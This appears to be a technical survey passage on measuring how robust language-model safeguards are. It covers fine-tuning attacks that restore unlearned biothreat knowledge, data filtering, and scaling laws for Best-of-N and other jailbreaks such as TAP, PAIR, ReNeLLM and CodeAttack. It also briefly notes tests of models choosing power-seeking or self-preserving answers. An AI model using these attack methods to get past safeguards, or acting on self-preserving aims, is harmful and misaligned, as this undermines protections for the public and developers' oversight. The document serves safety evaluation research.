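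In a much larger comparison, Che and colleagues applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama 3 8B, saved versions at several stages, and tested 65 models against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it. The table covers four of the methods, and its last column gives a conversation score, where higher is better.

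| Model | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Prompt attacks recovered little knowledge from RR, so a developer who ran only those attacks would have thought it was gone. Fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted these attacks, but judging by its conversation score, it had become almost useless as a chatbot.

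### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning attacks are informative even when a developer never releases the weights, because a search over prompts gives only a lower bound on what some prompt could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

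Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack will achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attack did better on five models. The estimate can also be far above what known prompts achieve. For RR, fine-tuning reached 66% and the best prompt 28%, and the experiment can't show whether the prompt searches missed a stronger attack or whether no prompt gets much further.

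Milder kinds of tampering better predicted which models would do worse under prompt attack. The results of deleting some of the weights and of fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text both correlated with the success of the private attack. When Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under prompt attack from four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, and all 65 models descend from one original, so the relationship may differ in models with another origin.

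### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Fine-tuning on biology papers could teach a model biology it never knew. One control for this is to train on some of the unlearned facts and test on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event took place does not reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the remaining fifth must come from what the model had kept. They calculated

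recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as the unlearning had not seriously damaged other abilities. Unlearning held up better when the facts were invented birthdays taught to the model after its original training. Tests that use made-up facts may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on real hazards.

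Deeb and Roger also give an exact standard for removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. U has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. No one can compute this for a real model, so accuracy on the held-back facts stands in for it, and a low score may only mean that the retraining was too weak.

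*BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and found that further training moved the model's answers back toward those it gave before unlearning, even when the training text had little to do with the unlearned material. Training on meaningless placeholder text (lorem ipsum) had a slight effect.

The rise in score after retraining is a poor way to compare methods, because a method that removed little at the start leaves little to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with the same accuracy before Deeb and Roger's retraining. In that comparison, the paper's addition to an existing method left less knowledge to recover.

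The other control is a model that never saw the data. The evaluator fine-tunes it and the unlearned model on the same text and measures how much of that text each needs to match an ordinary model. If the unlearned model needs much less, unlearning left some of the knowledge in place.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning with data filtering in small models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million. RMU had therefore left much of the subject in place.

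The result depends on how thoroughly the control's training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did a similar experiment on medicine with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. To catch up, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as their largest RMU model, and a model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many. Documents on other subjects contain scattered medical facts, so the first control was still trained on some medicine, which makes RMU look better by comparison than it should.

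*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model from random weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one, using a data-filtered model as the standard for comparison. Because the new model does not inherit the old one's weights, knowledge that no longer shows in the outputs is unlikely to pass to it. Rathi and Radford, reviewing this line of work, say that such a model can match one trained only on harmless data.

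### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest of these filtering studies. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter passed some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

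The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They scored no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that hides the other options to make test-taking tricks less useful. The team then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

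Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made Circuit Breakers ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is what one would expect if Circuit Breakers had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

Three hundred million tokens is still a small budget. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be the scarce resource, and point out that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

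Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a particular paper. Filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An attacker with a search tool could supply such texts, although the team notes that the attacker could then read them without the model's help. Circuit Breakers stopped models from using the supplied text, so the two protections complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

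Filtering also does not reliably change how a model behaves, as opposed to what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They hypothesize that this is because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any particular piece of knowledge.

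In practice, filters miss some unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories while trying to keep it from learning Spanish, and filtering quickly lost its effect when even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped through. Their alternative sets aside a small part of the network, lets text labelled as unwanted change only that part, and deletes it after training. Unlabelled Spanish text also tended to change mainly that part. In the biology experiment, a model trained this way needed 92 million tokens to catch up, as many as the strictly filtered model, and lost less ability on other subjects.

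Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual words from the training data reduced medical ability more than removing whole documents. Their largest word-filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. They also tested the common worry that a model ignorant of a subject can't learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the word-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

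### Slower to learn than an ignorant model

Relearning speed depends on more than how much a model still knows, because a model can be trained to learn a subject more slowly than one that never saw it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, once every 50 training steps, they reversed the training update on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. At one billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, and lost little general ability.

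The suppressed model had seen more medical text than the filtered one, so it can't have learned more slowly because it knew less medicine. The training must have made medicine harder for it to learn. Deeb and Roger had warned that relearning time would be a misleading test of methods built to slow down fine-tuning. *UNO* (2025) found the same effect in image generators on handwritten digits, where unlearned models regained less than a model retrained without the data, but on photographs of faces they regained more.

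An unlearned model that relearns much faster than a model that never had the knowledge must therefore have kept some of it. If it relearns slowly, it may lack the knowledge, or something may be obstructing relearning. The difference may not matter to someone releasing the weights, as long as the obstruction lasts. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks, it lasted only in part. By the end, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model whose training data was filtered by document, but no longer did worse than the one whose data was filtered by word.

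Token counts from these studies cannot be compared directly, because the studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model took 0.10 million tokens to predict medical prose about as well as an unfiltered model, which mostly requires learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues' models were still resistant to learning specific facts about biological threats after 300 million tokens.

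### Is depth one quantity?

Data filtering resists fine-tuning better than refusal training and unlearning do, but the order of those two is much less clear. A single scale of depth would rank filtering deepest, then unlearning, then refusal training. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, however, fine-tuning on ten permitted texts restored more knowledge to the model unlearned with RMU than to the one trained to refuse.

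Other attacks reverse the ranking. Circuit Breakers fail after a little fine-tuning, which filtering resists, but they stop a model from using hazardous text in the prompt, and filtering does not. Filtered models also did worse than Circuit Breakers when the prompt contained 16 worked question-and-answer examples.

Che and colleagues measured how much each of the eleven attacks recovered from each of the 65 models. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in these results, which suggests roughly how many quantities depth involves. If depth were a single quantity, one pattern should have been nearly enough, and if every attack exploited a separate weakness, three would have fallen well short. The most important pattern separated the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology text from all the others.

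The right measure among these depends on what the attacker can do. If the model's weights are public, what matters is how much fine-tuning it takes to defeat the safeguard. When only the developer has the weights, the model needs to resist prompts, including those that supply the facts it lacks.

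## How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who can only send prompts can still send many of them, and may need only one to succeed. ASR@N is the attack success rate when the attacker may make up to N attempts per target. Testing a model with as many attempts as a determined attacker would make is expensive, so several groups have looked for formulas that predict ASR@N at large N from a small number of attempts.

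### Ten thousand variations of one request

The simplest attack of this kind is Best-of-N, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program makes small random changes to the letters and capitalisation of a harmful request, sends the result to the model, and repeats until a grader marks an answer as harmful or it reaches a set number of attempts. Each attempt is independent because the program does not use earlier answers to choose the next variation.

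Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every answer that the grader flagged. When they asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests. Its attack success rate rose to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. For GPT-4o, the rate was 50% after 100 attempts, which cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. The gap between a plain-request test and this search therefore depends on the number of attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it grew from 40 percentage points at 100 attempts to 77 at 10,000.

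Repetition alone explains little of this growth. After 500 attempts at each request, the success rate against GPT-4o was 56% with random changes to the prompt, 22 times the rate from repeating the plain request. Repeating plain requests had worked much better on Llama 2 7B Chat, though at a setting that made its output very random. Each random change produces a slightly different prompt with its own chance of getting a harmful answer, and for a few prompts that chance is much higher than for the plain request. When Hughes and colleagues resent the successful variations, the models gave a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

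Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025, did no better than the 2024 models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Random text changes got it to comply with 93% of the same 159 requests within 1,000 attempts according to one automatic grader, and 89% according to another. The nearest comparison for a 2026 frontier model is the prompt-injection attack on Gemini 4 Argon, where a larger budget also raised the success rate a good deal. That attack is only a rough guide to Best-of-N because it had a different aim and used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones.

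### One request gives way quickly, a list of them slowly

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds, counting both the random change to the prompt and the randomness of the answer. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. The chance that the request survives falls exponentially.

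The success rate over a whole benchmark rises much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR@N) fell roughly as a power of N, which is a straight line on log-log axes. They fitted the line using up to 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. For text prompts, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the more vulnerable models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can hold in the same data. Each request followed its own exponential curve, and the slow growth came from differences between requests in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After N attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on any request with p well above 1/N and has probably failed on any with p well below it. The benchmark's survival rate, the share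 of requests on which every attempt has failed, is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/N)ᵃ, the survival rate falls as N⁻ᵃ.

They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions survival follows a power law at large N only if the density of p across requests behaves like pᵃ⁻¹ near zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was the one model that did not fit the pattern. The success rate against it rose faster than any power law because Best-of-N succeeded on every request within its budget and the list had no very hard requests to slow the curve.

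### Deriving the survival law

Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

A small a puts many requests close to p = 0, and a large b makes high values of p rare. The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution:

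1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)ᴺ · pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ dp / B(a, b) = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The integral is easy because the factor (1 − p)ᴺ just adds N to the exponent of (1 − p), which leaves another Beta integral with b + N in place of b. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, the result is

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

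As N grows, the second bracket approaches N⁻ᵃ, so

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N⁻ᵃ

Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 4. The average of p, which equals ASR@1, is then a / (a + b), or 9.1%. The constant Γ(4.4) / Γ(4) is 1.69. The table compares the resulting success rates with those for a model on which every request has p = 9.1%.

| Attempts per request | Beta distribution, a = 0.4, b = 4 | Every request equally weak |
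|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | about 100% |

At large N, each tenfold increase in the budget leaves about 40% of the surviving requests still standing, because 10⁻⁰·⁴ is about 0.40. A larger a would make them fall faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

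For a given average p, ASR@N is always highest when the model is equally weak on every request. When requests differ, a few very weak ones account for much of the average, and repeated successes on the same request don't raise ASR@N. Real models show the same shortfall. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Best-of-N with 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. Against Gemma 2 9B, 4.28% of individual attempts succeeded. If every request had been equally weak, the attack would have succeeded on 99% of them, but it succeeded on 62%.

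The average can even be misleading about which of two defences is better. Zhang and colleagues also protected Gemma with SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it, and separately with a filter that screens requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the filter stopped 95.6%. But within 100 attempts per request, the attacker obtained 12 of the 100 targets under SAGE and 10 under the filter. More than 20 times as many attempts got past the filter as got past SAGE, but they yielded fewer of the targets. SAGE leaks on more targets partly because the model generates the safety verdict and the answer together, with the usual randomness, so every attempt gets a new verdict.

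All these calculations require attempts that differ. Zhang and colleagues discovered that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so they had in effect recorded one attempt 100 times. They fixed the setting, reran the experiments and now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

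Even if 100 attempts at a request all fail, 1,000 attempts may be very likely to produce a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.005, all 100 attempts fail 61% of the time, yet the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is more than 99%. Forecasts of ASR@1,000 miss this if they take each request's observed success rate over 100 attempts as its p and calculate 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. When all 100 attempts failed, the observed rate is zero, so the forecast is zero too.

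SABER instead estimates a and b from the success counts of all the requests together, allowing for the luck involved in 100 attempts. It then starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses the power law only for the remaining distance:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n / N)ᵃ

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, making 10,000 attempts per request to learn the true values. Its forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true figure was 92.6%, while SABER forecast 89.4% and the simpler method forecast 77.2%. A Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 cases. SABER's forecasts were more often too low than too high, which is dangerous because it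 can lead a developer to underestimate the risk. The same formula can also give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate.

The fits help explain why the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write adversarial text that is added to a request. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded more often than random text changes did, but by 15 attempts the random changes were ahead. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. The fitted distribution for ADV-LLM has a = 0.16 and b = 0.44, which means that it works almost every time on some requests and almost never on most of the others. Repetition therefore helps it less than it helps random changes, which have a modest chance on most requests. A tester who compared the two attacks on one attempt each would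 have chosen the weaker one for a long search.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already proposed fitting a Beta distribution in this way, for mathematical and coding problems as well as jailbreaks. They also explain why extending a straight line can mislead. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A more basic difficulty is that survival might be the sum of two power laws:

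1 − ASR@N = A / Nᵅ + B / Nᵝ

If A is much larger than B but α is larger than β, the A term dominates at small N and the B term at large N, so a tester who stops early fits the A term when the B term is the one that matters at large N. Since the requests that succeed least often determine the curve at large N, Kazdan and colleagues propose using most of the testing budget on those rather than giving every request the same number of attempts.

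A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so its forecast always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. If a filter always blocks a share π of the requests, the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but no method of this kind can show whether a request that has failed 10,000 times would eventually succeed or would always fail.

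### Does growth become exponential?

A power law means that the last few requests hold out for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack removes this protection. Let p_min be the lowest success chance of any request under the attack. Their result for large N can then be written as

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · (1 − p_min)ᴺ

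where C and ν are constants. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p_min is zero, the last factor equals one, and survival follows a power law. If even the safest request has some chance of giving way, the last factor eventually takes over and survival falls exponentially. With p_min = 0.001, that factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000.

Halder and colleagues compared plain requests with requests that had optimised text added by an attack. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the optimised text changed the growth in success over repeated attempts from roughly polynomial to much faster. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, growth stayed close to a power law even under attack. On this account, optimised text raises the average success rate, and against a weak model it also gives every request a higher minimum chance of success per attempt. Repeated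 attempts are then more likely to succeed even on the hardest requests.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and this reading of the exponential phase. A test list is finite, so it has a hardest request. Once N is well above 1/p_min, nearly all the other requests have succeeded at least once, and the survival curve follows the hardest request's exponential curve. A longer list would probably contain a harder request and delay the exponential phase. In Biroli's data on 400 requests, the exponential phase began later in larger random subsets.

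Biroli's alternative borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers. The chance that a given variation of a request succeeds is

p = exp(−α − η / T)

Here α is the request's own barrier, η is an extra random barrier that changes with each variation, and T controls how random the output is. Biroli caps p at 1. Under this model, requests that are very hard to break are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent of the apparent power law keeps growing with N. In attacks on the small model Qwen 2.5 3B, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of leveling off.

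Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request and predicted survival at up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. The advantage held under a stricter grader, which matters because a human check found that only 14% of the answers the main grader flagged for the 3B model were harmful. All the language models tested were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which chatbot users cannot do.

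The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. On any fixed list where every request has some chance of succeeding, survival must eventually decay exponentially, and optimised text that raises p_min will make that decay begin early enough for a tester to observe. It is still unknown whether the attack leaves some requests outside the list almost perfectly safe. Halder and colleagues would need much longer lists to rule that out, and Biroli did not test optimised text. For a developer, the disagreement matters mainly for the last few percent of requests, because both curves are close to 100% by then. Those requests could include the most dangerous ones, if developers have trained their models hardest to refuse them.

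Under Biroli's model, if two AI models have the same average barrier, attacks succeed on more requests at small budgets and fewer at large ones against the model whose barriers vary more. A developer who tests with ten attempts per request could therefore prefer the model that does worse at ten thousand.

### Rare failures across many different prompts

Best-of-N repeats one request, whereas a deployed model receives a huge number of different prompts, most of them only once. A developer who has tested only 900 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of the next 90,000 will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the elicitation probabilities of the tested prompts, which are informative even when no sampled answer was harmful. If the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in ten thousand among 1,000, a larger sample will probably contain a prompt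 with an even higher one.

Their method has three steps. It first converts each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The method then takes the ten highest-scoring prompts and plots each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points fall close to a straight line. The method fits this line and extends it to rarer prompts. To forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts, it reads off the score that one prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

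A straight line in ψ means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the example, p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ as the sample grows from 100 to 1,000 prompts, so the exponent shrinks by a third. It should shrink by another third at 10,000 prompts, giving a p of about 0.2%, and by another at 100,000, giving about 1.7%. A developer whose worst prompt in a test of 1,000 failed one time in 10,000 should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about one time in 60.

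To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling thousands of answers. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were that close.

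Some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even the large misses rarely exceeded a percentage point or two. The baseline, which fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the top-ten method tends to overestimate the risk.

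In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of information anywhere in the text. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some prompt would make the model include that information in more than half of its answers. They also tried ordinary system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. No one had written these system prompts to cause such answers, so the method also applies to accidental failures.

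Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### When the average is the right figure

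The worst prompt matters most when somebody is looking for it. In ordinary use nobody is, and the harm depends on how many bad answers people receive. If users send n prompts and the model answers each once, the expected number of failures is

n × average p

This number doesn't depend on the maximum of p or on how p varies between prompts. The two models in the ten-in-ten-thousand example would therefore do equal harm in ordinary use, although an attacker could do far more harm with one than with the other.

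Feng and colleagues reach a similar result for the chance of at least one failure. When every attempt uses a new request drawn at random, that chance is exactly 1 − (1 − average p)ᴺ. This formula treats all requests as equally weak, so it badly overestimates how many targets an attacker obtains by repeating attempts at each one. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, 100 attempts at each request obtain harmful answers to 74% of requests, while one attempt at each of 100 random requests is almost certain to produce at least one harmful answer.

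There is a strong case for judging accidental harm by the average rate. Halving that rate halves the expected number of failures, whereas removing the single worst prompt may prevent none if no user would have typed it. Jones and colleagues point out that optimised searches can also search the wrong kind of prompt and so miss failures that occur in practice.

A failure rate low enough to look reassuring is hard to measure. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day, and by the rule of three a tester would need about three million prompts without a failure to rule that rate out. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 tested prompts to forecast the chance of at least one failure among as many as 500,000, with an average error of about a factor of 20. They found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to elicit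 a failure.

An average also gives every failure the same weight. That is reasonable for rude answers, since a thousand of them are about a thousand times as bad as one. It makes less sense for instructions that could help someone kill many people, since a single complete answer may cause most of the harm and the person asking is likely to keep trying.

### An attacker who does not stay in the sample

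Both kinds of forecast assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Feng and colleagues note that a and b are specific to one set of requests, attack, model and grader, and that changing the requests may change the whole forecast. Jones and colleagues extrapolated only to larger numbers of prompts from the same distribution, and warn that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

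The formulas also assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so they don't apply to an attacker who learns. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks for this reason. In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, only the attackers who remembered their earlier attempts won any contests, so a tester who had only the results from attackers without memory would have had no successes to fit a curve to.

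Attackers also improve over time. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* examined more than 500 pairings in which one language model wrote jailbreaks against another, and found that more capable models were better attackers. A forecast of attack success based on today's attacking model is therefore likely to be too low once attackers can use a stronger model against the same target.

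## Comparing attacks and models at equal attacker budgets

An attack's success rate rises with extra attempts, so the rate alone cannot show which of two attacks is stronger or which of two models is safer. One attack may have had ten tries and the other a thousand. Giving both the same number of tries helps only partly, because one try may be a short message while another takes a long computation or an hour of someone's work. Two protocols from 2026 compare attacks at equal budgets, one measured in calls to the attacked model and the other in computation.

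### Eleven attacks with a hundred calls each

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer an attack gets from the target model as one call, including refusals and answers to warm-up prompts. The attack on a request ends when a grader marks an answer as harmful or after N calls, so the result is ASR@N with attempts counted in target calls. The protocol also reports the average number of calls per request and separately counts calls to any language model that helps the attacker.

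He and colleagues ran eleven published attacks on five models, with up to 100 calls for each of 200 requests from HarmBench. In one of them, TAP, an attacking language model grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to the text, succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. TAP still used fewer calls on average, 16.2 against 27.4, so an attacker would choose it to get most of the targets quickly, but Best-of-N to get nearly all of them.

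The table shows five of the attacks at the full budget. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites one prompt based on the target model's last reply. In ReNeLLM, an attacking model rewords the request and sets it in a scenario. CodeAttack has eight fixed templates, so it uses at most eight calls.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five models | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
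| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | – |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |

An equal budget does not produce one ranking for all models. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead of Best-of-N after 100 calls.

Counting only target calls also leaves out a good deal of effort. ReNeLLM's count is only 3.9 calls, but before each call its attacking model may rewrite the request up to ten times. CodeAttack needs few calls because somebody else has already written the templates. One template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B on the first call, a rate that Best-of-N and PAIR did not match in ten calls. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their protocol ignores the manual work of writing templates, as well as the length and price of each call.

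A second experiment allowed only 20 calls to the target, used requests from another benchmark, and included three commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. The researchers also tested ReCode, their own attack, which makes one call to the attacking model for each call to the target.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attacking-model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
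| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 0 |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 49.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 18.7 |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% | 7.0 |

The last column averages over these three models and two open ones. With the same budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks safest of the three under TAP, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safest under ReNeLLM and ReCode. A developer comparing models therefore needs to use several attacks at a fixed budget.

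### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about four trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) for a 250-token answer. Computing a gradient also requires running the model backwards, which adds about twice as many operations as processing the tokens.

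Let R(λ) be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and C̄(λ) the average computation it has used per request by then, with nothing added after a success. The risk-compute curve plots R(λ) against C̄(λ) as λ grows. Its main summary is the compute to 50% risk:

C@0.5 = min { C̄(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

The measure is the average computation per request at the smallest step limit where the attack succeeds on half of the requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at ten steps and recorded the measure as infinite if the attack had not succeeded on half of the requests by then.

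They compared PAIR with two other attacks. GCG uses gradients to search for a suffix, testing 128 candidates at each step, and JailBroken picks at random from eight templates. The targets included four versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference training (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning trains it on tasks with checkable results.

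| Tulu 3 version | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% | JailBroken, TFLOPs to 50% | JailBroken, success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| Preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

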